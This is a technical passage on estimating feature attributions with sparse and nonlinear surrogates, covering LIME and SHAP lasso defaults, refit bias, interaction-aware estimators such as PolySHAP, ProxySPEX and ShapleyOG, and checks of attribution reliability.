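The remaining options set the penalty without estimating anything. One is to fix λ, but its value has to suit both the scale of the output and the budget. If t stays the same as m grows, the bias from shrinkage never disappears. The other is to fix the number of features, K. *5.7 Local Surrogate (LIME)* describes starting with a penalty so large that no feature enters, then lowering it until K features have entered. This makes the explanation easy to read, but it returns K features however many matter.

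### Choosing λ when m is below d

AIC and BIC fail in this case unless we get σ from another source. As λ falls, the lasso can add features until it reproduces every output. The RSS then approaches zero and its logarithm goes to minus infinity, which no penalty per feature can offset, so both criteria select the densest fit available. The usual estimate of σ, from the residuals of a full least-squares fit, also fails because that fit reproduces every output too.

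Cross-validation still works in principle, but each fit uses fewer masks. By Wainwright's formula, recovering three features among 98 takes about 31 masks. With 32 masks split into five groups, each fit uses only 25 or 26. The error curve is also noisy, because each group's error is measured on only six or seven masks. Its minimum can fall at almost any penalty, and the one-standard-error rule tends to select very few features or none.

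The iterated theoretical threshold is the safest of the automatic rules at such budgets. It tends to select too few features, which is better than too many when there aren't enough evaluations to identify many features reliably. A fixed K is also workable if K is far below m. The refit on K features has K + 1 unknowns, and its error peaks as that number approaches m, as in any other regression.

### What the LIME package does

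Ribeiro and colleagues' 2016 algorithm selects K features with the lasso and refits them by least squares. The package offers this only as one of several options. In the copy of its code on uithub, they work as follows:

| Option | How it selects K features |
|---|---|
| `forward_selection` | Adds one feature at a time, each time the one that most improves an unpenalized weighted fit |
| `highest_weights` | Fits a ridge regression with penalty 0.01 to all features and keeps the K largest coefficients |
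| `lasso_path` | Computes the lasso solutions for all penalties and takes the weakest penalty that leaves at most K features |
| `none` | Keeps all features |
| `auto` (default) | Forward selection if K is at most 6, highest weights otherwise |

Whichever selection option is used, the package then refits the selected features by ridge regression, with a penalty of 1 and the kernel weights, and reports those coefficients. So even `lasso_path` does not return lasso coefficients. A user can replace the final ridge regression with another regression method, but the default feature selection still doesn't use lasso.

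LIME's documentation gives a default K of 10 for tables, so the `auto` rule selects the features with the highest weights. For images the default is 100,000, more than any usual number of superpixels, so none are removed and the result is a plain ridge fit. Many published "LIME" results therefore involve no lasso, and the lasso's recovery guarantees don't apply to them. The R version has the same `auto` rule, according to R-universe's *Package 'lime'*. Captum, a separate library, uses whatever surrogate model the user supplies.

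When masks are plentiful and uncorrelated, all three selection methods pick the K features with the largest least-squares coefficients. They differ when masks are few or correlated. With fewer masks than features, a ridge fit with such a small penalty is close to the minimum-norm solution. In the earlier example, which had 32 masks and 100 features, ten of them real, only six or seven of the ten largest minimum-norm coefficients belonged to real features. The highest-weights option would select roughly the same ten, and the refit can't restore the three or four real features it missed.

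Because the selection method switches at K = 6, a user who asks for seven features instead of six may get a set that omits some of the original six. For small K, it is better to name `lasso_path` or `forward_selection` explicitly. Forward selection fits more regressions (585 to choose six features out of 100), but these are quick compared with running a large model.

The final penalty of 1 is negligible at the default budgets but not at small ones. For an image with 50 masks and typical kernel weights of 0.5, it shrinks the coefficients by about 14%. This hardly changes their ranking, but it means that coefficients from runs with different budgets can't be compared.

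### What SHAP's l1_reg option does

SHAP's KernelExplainer, the package's version of KernelSHAP, has an `l1_reg` option that filters features before the Shapley regression. SHAP's documentation describes the procedure as based on "a debiased lasso", which here means that one fit chooses the features and a second, unpenalized fit estimates their values. In statistics, the term usually refers to a different method, a correction that gives every feature an estimate. Users can choose AIC or BIC, set the penalty α directly, or fix the number of features, as in `num_features(10)`.

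Under the old default, `auto`, the filter ran only if the budget covered less than 20% of all possible masks, and it used AIC. At the default budget of 2d + 2,048 evaluations, the filter therefore ran for 14 or more features. The current default, `num_features(10)`, has no such condition.

SHAP's *Release notes* said in January 2019 that the default, `auto`, would eventually be replaced by `num_features(10)`. A runtime warning, preserved in a tutorial by Contextual AI, said this would happen in version 0.29, which came out that May. According to the documentation, the default changed only in version 0.47.0, and the notes for that release, from March 2025, don't mention it. Someone who upgraded from an earlier version and explained a table with 100 columns would have seen at least 90 attributions become zero, with no change to the model or the data.

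Other libraries have kept the old rule. `auto` is still the default in Seldon's manual and in the GPU version of the explainer from RAPIDS. Two people who both report "KernelSHAP with default settings" may have used different estimators, so reports should state the package version and the value of `l1_reg`.

With thousands of masks and a hundred features, AIC keeps many idle features, whose refitted values are small, and drops few real ones. A cap of ten is harmless if at most ten features matter, but otherwise it drops real contributors however large the budget. With 11 features, for example, the default budget of 2,070 is enough to evaluate all 2,048 masks, so least squares would return the exact Shapley values, but the cap still sets one of them to zero.

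### Where a dropped feature's effect goes

Refitting undoes the shrinkage of the remaining features' coefficients. At t = 0.5 the lasso turned (5, 1, 0.3) into (4.5, 0.5, 0), and a refit on uniform masks restores the first two to 5 and 1 but leaves the third at 0. If the model is additive, half of feature 3's effect moves into the intercept, because half the masks contained it, and the other features are unaffected.

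The sum constraint for Shapley values leaves no free intercept to absorb the missing effect. Suppose v(z) = 5z₁ + z₂ + 0.3z₃, so that the Shapley values are 5, 1 and 0.3 and Δ = 6.3. If a filter drops feature 3, the refit must satisfy b₁ + b₂ = 6.3. With b₁ = a, the squared errors over the six masks that keep one or two features add up to

2(5 − a)² + 2(5.3 − a)² + a constant,

which is smallest at a = 5.15. (For three features, the Shapley kernel weights these six masks equally.) The result is (5.15, 1.15, 0). The two remaining features each gain 0.15, which is 3% for feature 1 and 15% for feature 2.

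The equal split is no coincidence. Because the full Shapley regression is perfectly conditioned, the cheapest way to absorb a missing total is to spread it evenly. If a filter keeps K features and the dropped ones have Shapley values that sum to D, the refit therefore approaches

bⱼ = φⱼ + D/K for every kept feature,

whether or not feature j has anything to do with the dropped ones.

Many small omissions can add up. If ten of 50 features have a Shapley value of 0.5 and the other forty have 0.05, the default cap keeps the ten large ones and D is 2, so each of them rises from 0.5 to 0.7. That is a 40% error, although each dropped feature was only a tenth as important as a kept one. If one of the ten had a value of −0.1 instead, the added 0.2 would make it positive. More masks do not reduce this error, which is why the filtered estimates in Lin and colleagues' experiment did not improve with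 a larger budget after the filter had dropped a contributor. The refit is close to the true Shapley values only when the dropped values are negligible or cancel out.

Refitting also exaggerates the coefficients of idle features that the lasso selects. The lasso usually selects such a feature because its coefficient happened to be large in the sampled masks, and refitting on the same masks restores the full inflated coefficient. If feature 3 in the soft-thresholding table were idle, the lasso at t = 0.2 would give it a coefficient of 0.1, and the refit would give it 0.3. Refitting on new masks would remove this bias but require more evaluations.

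The filter is unnecessary for most tables. SHAP's default budget provides at least ten evaluations per feature for up to 256 features, which is enough for plain least squares to work well. According to Seldon's manual, setting `l1_reg` to 0 or `False` switches the filter off. A reader who wants a short list can fit all the features, show the ten largest attributions, and add one line with the sum of the rest. This keeps the total correct without inflating any attribution.

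### Lasso coefficients without a refit

Using the penalized coefficients directly avoids the redistribution but breaks the sum rule. The three coefficients (5, 1, 0.3) add up to 6.3 before thresholding at 0.5 and to 5 afterward, so about a fifth of the total is missing.

The result can be worse on Shapley-kernel masks with each mask's mean subtracted, unless more than half of the Shapley values are zero. For Shapley values of 5, 1 and 0.3, a tiny penalty lowers every coefficient by 1 and returns (4, 0, −0.7), so feature 2 gets zero and feature 3 gets the wrong sign.

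Imposing the sum constraint during the lasso fit doesn't solve the problem either. If all attributions are positive, their absolute values always add up to Δ, so the penalty is the same for every candidate and removes no features. In the three-feature example, the constrained lasso over all masks returns (5, 1, 0.3) for every λ. Getting a sparse list of Shapley values therefore requires either selecting features in a separate step or violating the sum constraint.

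Shapley and Banzhaf values are equal for features that play interchangeable roles in the model, but a lasso fit on a finite sample may give such features different coefficients. Suppose two of them both have a true coefficient of 1, and the sampled masks give nearly equal least-squares estimates of 1.1 and 0.9. At t = 1 the lasso gives 0.1 for the first and zero for the second, and a refit on the first alone increases the difference. A cap on the number of features can also separate equal features, even without sampling error. If 11 features each add exactly 1 to the output, SHAP's default cap leaves one at zero, and the sum constraint raises the other ten to 1.1.

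## When features interact or many of them matter

A sparse additive fit can fail because many features each have a small effect, which violates the sparsity assumption, or because features act jointly, which violates the additivity assumption. Running more evaluations fixes only the first problem.

Suppose there are 100 features, all with equally large effects and no interactions. Any ten account for only a tenth of the output's variance over uniform masks, so no short list can represent them all. With m masks, where m is less than 100, the minimum-norm fit predicts about m/100 of the variance on new masks. The lasso generally does no better, because there are no irrelevant features to leave out. With about 101 or more masks, least squares is exact.

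Suppose instead that the output is 1 if a mask keeps all of three particular features, and 0 otherwise. Even the best additive function explains only 43% of the variance. The table compares the share of variance that each fit predicts on new masks, assuming in the second case that we already know which three features matter.

| Masks | 100 equal effects, no interactions | Three features that act only together |
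|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 64 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 101 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

At 32 masks the two fits look equally poor, and telling them apart requires more masks. Real inputs often have both problems, so the curve rises slowly and then levels off below 1.

When many features each have a small effect, it helps to sample more masks, use ridge regression instead of the lasso, or use larger units such as paragraphs, which reduce the number of features d. Adding interaction terms would only increase the number of coefficients to estimate.

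### How much an additive surrogate can explain

The 43% comes from a short calculation. Let the output be 1 if a mask keeps all of q features and 0 otherwise, and write xⱼ for the mask's entries in the ±1 coding. Then zⱼ = (1 + xⱼ)/2, and multiplying out gives

v = z₁z₂…z_q = (1/2^q)·(1 + all single xⱼ + all products of two + … + x₁x₂…x_q).

The bracket contains 2^q terms with equal coefficients. Over uniform masks, all of them except the constant have variance 1 and are uncorrelated with each other, so each contributes the same amount to the variance of v. Only q of these 2^q − 1 terms involve a single feature. An additive surrogate therefore explains a share of

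q/(2^q − 1).

Counting the products of two or three features as well shows how much interaction terms would help:

| Features that must all be present | Additive | With pairs | With pairs and triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 2 | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| q = 3 | 43% | 86% | 100% |
| q = 5 | 16% | 48% | 81% |
| q = 10 | 1% | 5% | 17% |

The additive coefficients are still correct averages, with each of the q features getting its Banzhaf value, 1/2^(q−1). But the surrogate no longer describes the model. For q = 5, it predicts 0.19 for the complete input, while the model outputs 1.

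The share of variance that an additive surrogate explains also depends on the masks. If the sampling keeps each feature with probability p, the share is q·p^(q−1)·(1 − p)/(1 − p^q). For q = 5, this is 80% at p = 0.9, compared with 16% at p = 1/2. Someone who only wants to know about small deletions may therefore not need interaction terms, since a high p deletes few features.

### Redundant evidence and parity

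Redundant evidence behaves differently, as when two sentences state the same fact and either one is enough for the model's answer (an OR). The table compares this case with two sentences that the model needs together (an AND), and with parity, where the output is 1 if exactly one of the two is present.

| Function | Output with none, one, both | Banzhaf and Shapley values | Leave-one-out | Additive share |
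|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0, 0, 1 | ½ and ½ | 1 and 1 | 67% |
| OR | 0, 1, 1 | ½ and ½ | 0 and 0 | 67% |
| Parity | 0, 1, 0 | 0 and 0 | −1 and −1 | 0% |

AND and OR get identical attributions, although deleting one sentence eliminates the answer for AND and changes nothing for OR. The coefficient of the product x₁x₂ distinguishes them, since it is +¼ for AND and −¼ for OR. For OR, the additive surrogate predicts 1.25 for the complete input and 0.75 after either sentence is deleted, but the output is 1 in both cases.

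Masks that keep most of the input make this worse. At an inclusion probability of p = 0.9, the additive share rises to 95% for AND but falls to 18% for OR, since the OR output changes only in the rare masks that remove both sentences. A high inclusion probability is therefore a poor choice for prompts that contain repeated information.

An additive fit cannot detect parity. In the ±1 coding, parity of two features is a constant plus a term in the product x₁x₂, so with uniform masks every additive coefficient converges to zero, as it would for features with no effect. Parity of five features has no single-feature terms and no products of two, three or four features, so a search that builds up from smaller terms finds none to extend. Exact parity is probably rare in practice, but two negations in one sentence come close, because deleting either one reverses the meaning and deleting both restores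 it.

### What interaction terms cost

Adding products of features to the surrogate lets it model interactions. With d features, there are about d²/2 pairs and d³/6 triples, so 100 features give 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. Least squares needs at least one evaluation per unknown, so few users could run enough evaluations to fit all the triples.

Sparsity reduces the number of evaluations far more than the amount of computation. The function that requires three features has seven nonzero coefficients in the ±1 coding. Wainwright's formula gives about 176 masks for finding seven columns among 166,750 without noise. This is only a rough guide, because the product columns are uncorrelated but not independent. The lasso still has to process every column, and including all products of up to five features would increase the number of columns to 79 million.

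The coding also matters. In the 0/1 coding, the same function is the single product z₁z₂z₃, so it has only one nonzero coefficient. But the columns in this coding are strongly correlated, which makes it harder for the lasso to select the right terms. Under uniform masks, for example, z₁z₂ has a correlation of 0.58 with z₁.

### Reading Shapley values from a polynomial

Interaction terms can also improve the estimates of ordinary attributions, because they remove part of the remainder that would otherwise act as noise. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026), in *PolySHAP*, extended the Shapley regression in this way. The user chooses a collection of feature sets T, each with at least two members, and fits

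v(none) + Σⱼ bⱼzⱼ + Σ_T b_T·(product of zⱼ over the features in T).

The masks keep their Shapley-kernel weights, and all the coefficients together must sum to Δ = v(all) − v(none). The Shapley value of feature j is then

φⱼ = bⱼ + Σ b_T/|T|, summed over the sets T that contain j,

where |T| is the number of features in T. Each interaction is thus split evenly among its members.

If all masks are evaluated, this formula gives the exact Shapley values no matter which sets the user includes. For example, with three features and v = 12z₁z₂z₃, the best fit that includes the pairs but not the triple gives each feature a coefficient of −2 and each pair a coefficient of 6. This polynomial is wrong on all six masks that keep one or two features. But each feature belongs to two pairs, so its Shapley value is −2 + 3 + 3 = 4, which is correct.

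A poor choice of interactions can waste evaluations on estimating coefficients that don't help, but it can't change the values to which the estimates converge. This is because the additive fit projects v onto a space of simple functions, and the polynomials form a larger space that contains it. Projecting v onto the larger space and then onto the smaller one gives the same result as projecting it directly onto the smaller one.

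Fumagalli and colleagues also proved that KernelSHAP with paired masks returns exactly the same Shapley values as a polynomial that includes all pairs of features and is fitted to the same masks, provided that the masks determine the polynomial. For 100 features, the polynomial has 5,050 coefficients and KernelSHAP has 100. They conjectured that, under pairing, a fit up to order four would likewise give the same values as a fit up to order three, and so on for every odd order. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* proved this. In the ±1 coding, a product of an even number of features has the same value for a mask and its complement, while a product of an odd number changes sign. The even and odd products are therefore orthogonal in a paired sample, so the even products can't affect the attributions.

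Under paired sampling, triples are therefore the first terms worth adding. Fumagalli and colleagues tested them on 15 value functions with up to 20,000 evaluations. Including all triples gave the lowest errors on five tabular data sets with 8 to 30 features. With 60 or more features, the evaluation budget covered only a small share of the triples, and the improvement was modest.

### SPEX and ProxySPEX

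Long inputs have too many candidate interactions to list them all. SPEX (Kang et al., 2025) finds the important ones by searching for large Fourier coefficients, which are the coefficients in the ±1 coding. It uses a sparse Fourier transform, which evaluates the model on structured sets of masks so that the coefficients add up in groups. If few coefficients are large, most groups contain at most one of them, and SPEX identifies it by evaluating the model again with chosen features switched.

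Once the coefficients are known, the attributions follow directly. Write f_T for the coefficient of the product over T. The Banzhaf value of feature j is twice its own coefficient, and its Shapley value is

φⱼ = 2·Σ f_T/|T|, summed over the sets T of odd size that contain j.

For the term 12z₂z₃z₄ in the earlier example, every coefficient is 12/8 = 1.5. Each of the three features therefore has a Banzhaf value of 3 and a Shapley value of 2·(1.5 + 0.5) = 4.

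SPEX can handle about 1,000 features, but it needs about 20,000 evaluations for interactions of up to five among 100 features. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced this number about tenfold by also using the fact that important interactions were mostly extensions of smaller important ones. They found this pattern by running SPEX on 20 inputs each from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. When a set of features had a large coefficient, more than 80% of the sets obtained by dropping one member had large coefficients too.

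Boosted trees are good at finding such structure. They are sums of decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones, and a tree that splits on one feature can then split on another that interacts with it. ProxySPEX evaluates the model on uniform masks, fits boosted trees to the outputs and computes the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly. It then keeps the largest coefficients and refits them by regression if this does better in cross-validation. About 200 coefficients were enough.

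The main comparison with the lasso used four kinds of input:

| Data | Features | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 256–512 words | DistilBERT, a small language model |
| HotpotQA, questions on Wikipedia articles | 64–128 sentences | Llama |
| DROP, reading comprehension | 256–512 words | Llama |
| MS-COCO, images with captions | 60–85 image patches and words | CLIP, an image-text model |

Each input with d features got 2, 4, 6 or 8 times d·log₂ d masks, or about 1,300 to 5,300 masks for 100 features. The score was the share of variance that the surrogate predicted on 1,000 new masks. On average, ProxySPEX scored about 15% to 25% higher than the lasso, and its lead grew with the number of masks because the lasso's score leveled off. SPEX was competitive with the lasso only at the larger numbers of masks.

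Even the smallest of these budgets provided about 12 masks per feature, so the lasso's plateau points to interactions rather than to many small effects. These results don't conflict with ContextCite's success with an additive fit, since ContextCite used at most 256 masks and its main score measured only whether the surrogate ranked masks correctly.

Butler and colleagues also used each method to find the features whose removal would change the output most. When features interact, this requires searching over combinations, which they did by solving an integer program. Removing the features selected with ProxySPEX changed the output over 20% more than removing those selected with the lasso.

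In another experiment, Butler and colleagues used attention heads as the features. They studied three groups of three consecutive layers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with 96 heads. The value function was the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about US history when only some of the heads were active. For each group, they evaluated 5,000 random masks, which took about two and a half hours, and used the fitted surrogates to decide which heads to keep. On the remaining 111 questions, the heads chosen using ProxySPEX gave higher accuracy than those chosen using the lasso or by taking the best of 5,000 random selections. With 111 questions, an accuracy near 60% has a standard error of almost five percentage points, so small differences mean little. In the surrogates, interactions also accounted for more of the variation in the later layers, especially interactions between heads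 in the same layer.

ProxySPEX depends on interactions with large effects also having large effects among subsets of their features. In simulations with ten products of five features each and no smaller terms, the trees performed poorly. These products are the parity functions described above, so no first split reduces a greedy tree's error.

### Tree surrogates with a correction

Trees can also serve as the surrogate themselves, since fast algorithms compute their exact Shapley values. But the Shapley values of an imperfect tree model are not those of v, and more masks needn't close the gap. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, add a correction. Shapley values are linear in v, so for any surrogate f

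φ(v) = φ(f) + φ(v − f).

One computes φ(f) exactly from the trees and estimates φ(v − f) by applying an averaging estimator to the errors v(z) − f(z). The better the trees fit, the smaller the errors and the less the estimate varies from sample to sample.

The trees' errors on their own training masks are misleadingly small. Witter and colleagues therefore divide the masks into ten parts, train the trees on nine, use the tenth to compute the correction, and average the results over all ten choices of the held-out part. The estimates are unbiased no matter how badly the trees fit. With k parts and on the order of k²·d/(εδ) masks, the squared error is at most ε times a weighted squared error of the worst-fitting surrogate, with probability 1 − δ. If f is linear and the same masks are used for fitting and correcting, the correction is zero and the method reduces to Leverage SHAP.

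With 40 evaluations per feature on eight data sets, the corrected trees had an average relative squared error of 0.00014, compared with 0.00046 for Leverage SHAP and 0.00088 for KernelSHAP. With few evaluations, the corrected trees did worse than KernelSHAP. They had an advantage on half of the data sets because the models being explained were random forests. The models for the other half were neural networks, and on one of these data sets, Adult, the corrected trees still reduced the error by a factor of 31.

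The method also works for Banzhaf and related values. Across 12 such targets, corrected trees had 390 times less error than the best earlier estimator. Most of that came from the correction scheme, since a linear surrogate with the same correction reduced the error by a factor of 70.

*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* proposes OddSHAP, which combines trees with a polynomial. It samples masks in pairs, uses boosted trees to find the largest odd interactions, and then runs the Shapley regression on the single features and these interactions. It allows one unknown for every ten evaluations. With fewer than 10d evaluations, it cannot include interactions and returns the trees' own Shapley values.

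The paper compared these methods at roughly 75 to 115 evaluations per feature. The table shows each method's mean squared error divided by that of Leverage SHAP, so a value below 1 means a smaller error than the linear fit's. The first two rows are for neural networks and the others are for boosted trees.

| Data (features) | Trees alone | Corrected trees | PolySHAP with triples | OddSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
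| Movie reviews (14) | 4.7 | 0.40 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Images (16) | 1.3 | 0.29 | 1.1 | 0.37 |
| Real estate (15) | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.0009 | 0.0015 |
| Breast cancer (30) | 13 | 9.4 | 1.3 | 0.13 |
| Synthetic, independent (60) | 1.9 | 0.37 | – | 0.06 |
| Synthetic, correlated (60) | 12 | 3.0 | – | 0.25 |
| NHANES (79) | 1.1 | 0.39 | – | 0.09 |
| Communities (101) | 7.1 | 0.75 | – | 0.17 |

Without a correction, trees were worse than the linear fit on seven of the eight data sets. Corrected trees were worse on two, including the breast cancer data, where their error was nine times that of the linear fit. In Witter and colleagues' test on breast cancer data, the trees' error was only a third of the linear fit's. The two tests differed in the model being explained and in the tree software, so the benefit of a tree surrogate evidently depends on such details.

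Adding terms for triples of features reduced the error about a thousandfold for the real-estate model but did not reduce it for the two neural networks, even though the budget was large enough to fit every triple. The same paper found that interactions of five or more features were negligible in tree models but substantial in the neural networks. Results on tree models may therefore overstate how well low-order polynomials would work on a language model.

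### Gaussian processes that choose the masks

All the methods so far fix the sampling scheme in advance. If one evaluation means retraining a model, it may pay to choose each mask in light of the earlier results. Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues (2026), in *ShaplEIG*, do this with a Gaussian process, a surrogate that gives a prediction and an uncertainty for every mask. It assumes that the outputs for two masks have the covariance

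σ²·(product of βⱼ over the features on which the masks differ),

where σ² is the overall variance and each βⱼ lies between 0 and 1. A βⱼ close to 1 means that switching feature j hardly changes the output. Nothing in this assumption requires v to be additive or to have only low-order interactions.

Because Shapley values are linear in v, their estimates and uncertainties can be computed from the Gaussian process with a formula. At each step, the method evaluates the mask that it expects will most reduce the uncertainty about all the Shapley values, then re-estimates the βⱼ. These estimates make the procedure adaptive, because once it is clear which features matter, the method can choose masks that differ in those features, whereas leverage sampling treats all masks of the same size alike. A linear surrogate with a fixed noise level wouldn't adapt in this way, since its uncertainty depends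 only on which masks have been evaluated and not on the outputs.

The tests covered 15 value functions with 8 to 101 features and budgets of up to 512 evaluations. ShaplEIG was the most accurate method on most of these functions, and on the rest another method beat it only slightly and over short ranges of the budget. Part of its advantage comes from the surrogate, because a Gaussian process with leverage sampling was sometimes nearly as accurate. Always evaluating the mask with the most uncertain output was often worse than choosing masks at random.

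This accuracy takes a lot of computation. A run of 2,048 evaluations could take 23 hours, not counting the time to evaluate the model. ShapleyOG, by Rundel and colleagues, reduced this overhead by a factor of 233 to 1,634 with almost no loss of accuracy. It evaluates masks in pairs and models only half the difference between the two outputs, which halves the number of observations. It re-estimates the βⱼ only when the number of evaluations reaches a power of two.

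Averaged over 14 value functions with 14 to 111 features, ShapleyOG had the lowest error at every budget from 256 to 8,192 evaluations. OddSHAP came second and needed up to about twice as many evaluations to reach the same accuracy. OddSHAP reaches a given accuracy sooner when each evaluation takes 0.01 seconds, but ShapleyOG is more accurate for the same total time when each takes 0.1 seconds or more. ShapleyOG was less accurate than other methods on some problems with at most 20 features, and the reason is unknown.

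### When to keep the linear fit

For Shapley values, the choice depends mainly on the number of evaluations per feature and on how long each one takes:

| Evaluations | Slow model (0.1 seconds or more per evaluation) | Fast model |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than d | Lasso, if few features matter | Lasso, if few features matter |
| About 2d to 10d | ShapleyOG | Linear fit with paired sampling |
| More than 10d | ShapleyOG, or OddSHAP at very large budgets | OddSHAP |

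None of the comparisons above tested budgets below d evaluations. ShapleyOG evaluates 2d + 2 masks before it starts choosing, and a tree surrogate has little to learn from when there are fewer masks than features. A sparse additive fit is therefore the best-supported option for a long prompt with a few dozen evaluations, even if the model has interactions. The evidence for fast models is mixed between d and 5d evaluations. According to Witter and colleagues, ProxySPEX is more accurate than KernelSHAP in that range and less accurate above it.

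The linear fit is also sufficient when features interact mostly in pairs, since paired sampling removes the effect of those interactions on Shapley values. More complex surrogates help most when three or more features interact strongly and there are enough model evaluations to estimate how they interact.

For very fast models, evaluating more masks can be a better use of time than fitting a better surrogate. On larger problems, ShapleyOG takes about 15 minutes to process 8,192 evaluations. In that time, a model that needs a millisecond per evaluation could evaluate 900,000 more masks, which would reduce the squared error of a linear fit about a hundredfold.

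## Checking an attribution before relying on it

A fit returns attributions even when the masks don't support them, and theory rarely shows whether they do. For instance, Garreau and Mardaoui proved that LIME's unpenalized coefficients for images converge as the number of masks grows, but the number that guarantees this in their theorem includes the factor d⁷·exp(4/ν²). At the default kernel width of ν = 0.25, the exponential alone is about 6 × 10²⁷. One therefore has to check each fit, starting with the checks that need no model evaluations.

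### Five checks, in order

The first check is the rank and condition number of the weighted design, computed after subtracting each column's weighted mean to account for the intercept and multiplying each row by the square root of its weight. The rank should be d, or d − 1 for a Shapley regression with the sum constraint. If it is lower, the fit is underdetermined. The condition number is the largest singular value divided by the smallest nonzero one, and it shows how unevenly the masks measure different combinations of features. For m uniform masks, it is about (√m + √d)/(√m − √d). With 100 features, this gives 42 at 110 masks, 5.8 at 200 and 1.9 at 1,000. The check detects repeated masks, too few masks relative to d, and features that always switch together. It doesn't use the model's outputs, so it misses interactions. A lasso with fewer masks than features always fails this check, so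 the margin calculation described earlier replaces it in that case.

The next check is to compare the effective number of evaluations with d. A small value suggests that the kernel is too narrow or that the corrections for the sampling are uneven. This check does not detect repeated samples, so the 400 copies of the full input described earlier would still count as 400 effective evaluations.

The third check is prediction error on held-out masks, drawn the same way as the masks used for fitting. The usual summary is R², which is one minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the outputs. A low value can mean a poor fit, a large non-additive remainder, or both. With 100 held-out masks and roughly normal errors, the measured mean squared error has a standard error of about 14% of its value. In Tan and colleagues' tests of LIME at width 0.25, R² was close to zero even with 2,048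 masks, so the surrogate was nearly constant and its ranking of features meant little.

The next check is to repeat the whole fit with fresh masks and compare the sizes and signs of the coefficients as well as the lists of top features. The lists can overlap by chance. Two random top-10 lists drawn from d features share 100/d features on average, which is one when d is 100 but more than eight when d is 12. To compare rankings across several runs, *BayLIME* (2020) uses Kendall's W, which rises from 0 to 1 as the rankings agree. Kendall's W ignores the sizes of the coefficients, so the paper adds an index of how much each coefficient varies between runs. Repeating the fit can reveal sampling error, but not a mistake that every run shares.

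A final check is to double the number of masks, which detects errors that repeat from run to run but shrink with more masks. In the earlier example with 100 features, the minimum-norm estimate of a coefficient of 10 would rise from about 3.2 at 32 masks to 6.4 at 64. This check misses errors that don't depend on the number of masks, such as those caused by SHAP's default cap of ten features.

### Why accurate predictions do not prove recovery

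Suppose a sampler keeps or removes two sentences together in 95% of masks, and the model uses only the first, with v = 2z₁. A surrogate that splits the credit equally, z₁ + z₂, is wrong only when one sentence is kept without the other, so it predicts 95% of the variance. A surrogate that credits only the wrong sentence, with a coefficient of 1.8 and a suitable intercept, still predicts 81%. Masks that switch the two sentences separately can expose both errors, but new masks from the same sampler can't.

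Uniform masks don't have this problem. In the ±1 coding, the expected squared error on held-out masks is the variance of the remainder plus the sum of squared errors in the coefficients. But the user sees only the total and can't tell how much of it comes from errors in the coefficients.

Accuracy on random masks is also weak evidence of accuracy near the original input. Tan and colleagues found that LIME's samples of ImageNet images differed from the original by about 0.7 times the length of the image vector, which is the difference made by blacking out half of an image. Anyone who wants to know the effect of small deletions should measure the error separately on the full input and on masks that remove one to five features.

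### How unstable the explanations are in practice

In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) ran LIME 20 times per prediction, using 1,000 perturbed inputs per run and the lasso to select features. Each row of the table covers one prediction and gives the average overlap between the runs' lists of top features, measured as shared entries divided by all entries.

| Model and data | Features | Top 1 | Top 2 | Top 3 | Top 4 | Top 5 |
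|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, breast cancer | 30 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Recurrent network, sepsis patient 1 | 600 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Recurrent network, sepsis patient 2 | 600 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.18 |

An overlap of 0.18 means that two lists of five typically share one or two features. The sepsis fits used fewer than two perturbations per feature. Their features were 25 measurements at each of 24 successive hours, so neighboring readings may well have had similar effects. With up to 100,000 perturbations and a stopping rule described below, every overlap rose to at least 0.78.

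A small budget is less likely to explain the breast cancer result, which used 33 perturbations per feature. The runs agreed on the top three features but not on the rest. With up to 10,000 perturbations, the first four positions became stable, but two features with similar effects still alternated in fifth place. *DLIME* (2019) also reported that explanations differed across ten runs with 5,000 perturbations each. A long list can therefore be unstable even when its first entries are reliable.

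### Estimating the uncertainty

For KernelSHAP without a penalty, Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, estimate the error from the masks one has already evaluated:

1. Divide the m masks into batches of m₀ and fit each batch separately.
2. Compute the variance of each attribution across the batches, and multiply it by m₀/m to get the variance of the full fit.
3. Divide the largest standard deviation by the gap between the largest and smallest attributions. Call the result ρ.
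4. Stop if ρ is below a chosen t, such as 0.01. Otherwise, forecast the total budget as m·(ρ/t)².

If 400 masks give ρ = 0.03, the forecast for t = 0.01 is 3,600 masks. In Covert and Lee's tests, the forecasts started somewhat too high and improved as masks accumulated. They also found almost no bias over 250 runs on a census prediction, so variance is a fair measure of the total error here.

The scaling in step 2 requires many more than d masks per batch. With 100 features and batches of 110 masks, each batch is near the error peak, and the estimated variance for 1,100 masks is about 11 times too large. The stopping rule can also end sampling too early. If one attribution is 10 and all the others are below 0.1, a standard deviation just under 0.1 satisfies the rule at t = 0.01, although the order of the others is mostly noise.

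Covert and Lee inferred from experiments that the variance falls as 1/m. Mayer and Wüthrich proved it, and showed that the errors become normal with a covariance that one can estimate from a single fit:

(XᵀX)⁻¹ · (Σᵢ rᵢ²·xᵢxᵢᵀ) · (XᵀX)⁻¹,

where X is the design after eliminating the sum constraint, xᵢ is its row for mask i and rᵢ is that mask's residual. The formula matched 1,000 simulated runs at 256 masks, but with four features there are only 14 masks to draw from. When m is close to d, the residuals are too small and so is the estimated error.

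Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, treat the coefficients as random. Before any evaluation, each coefficient has a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ². Each output equals the linear prediction plus a normal error with variance σ²/wᵢ. Given σ² and the outputs, the coefficients then follow a normal distribution centered on the ridge solution with λ = 1, with covariance

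σ²·(ZᵀWZ + I)⁻¹.

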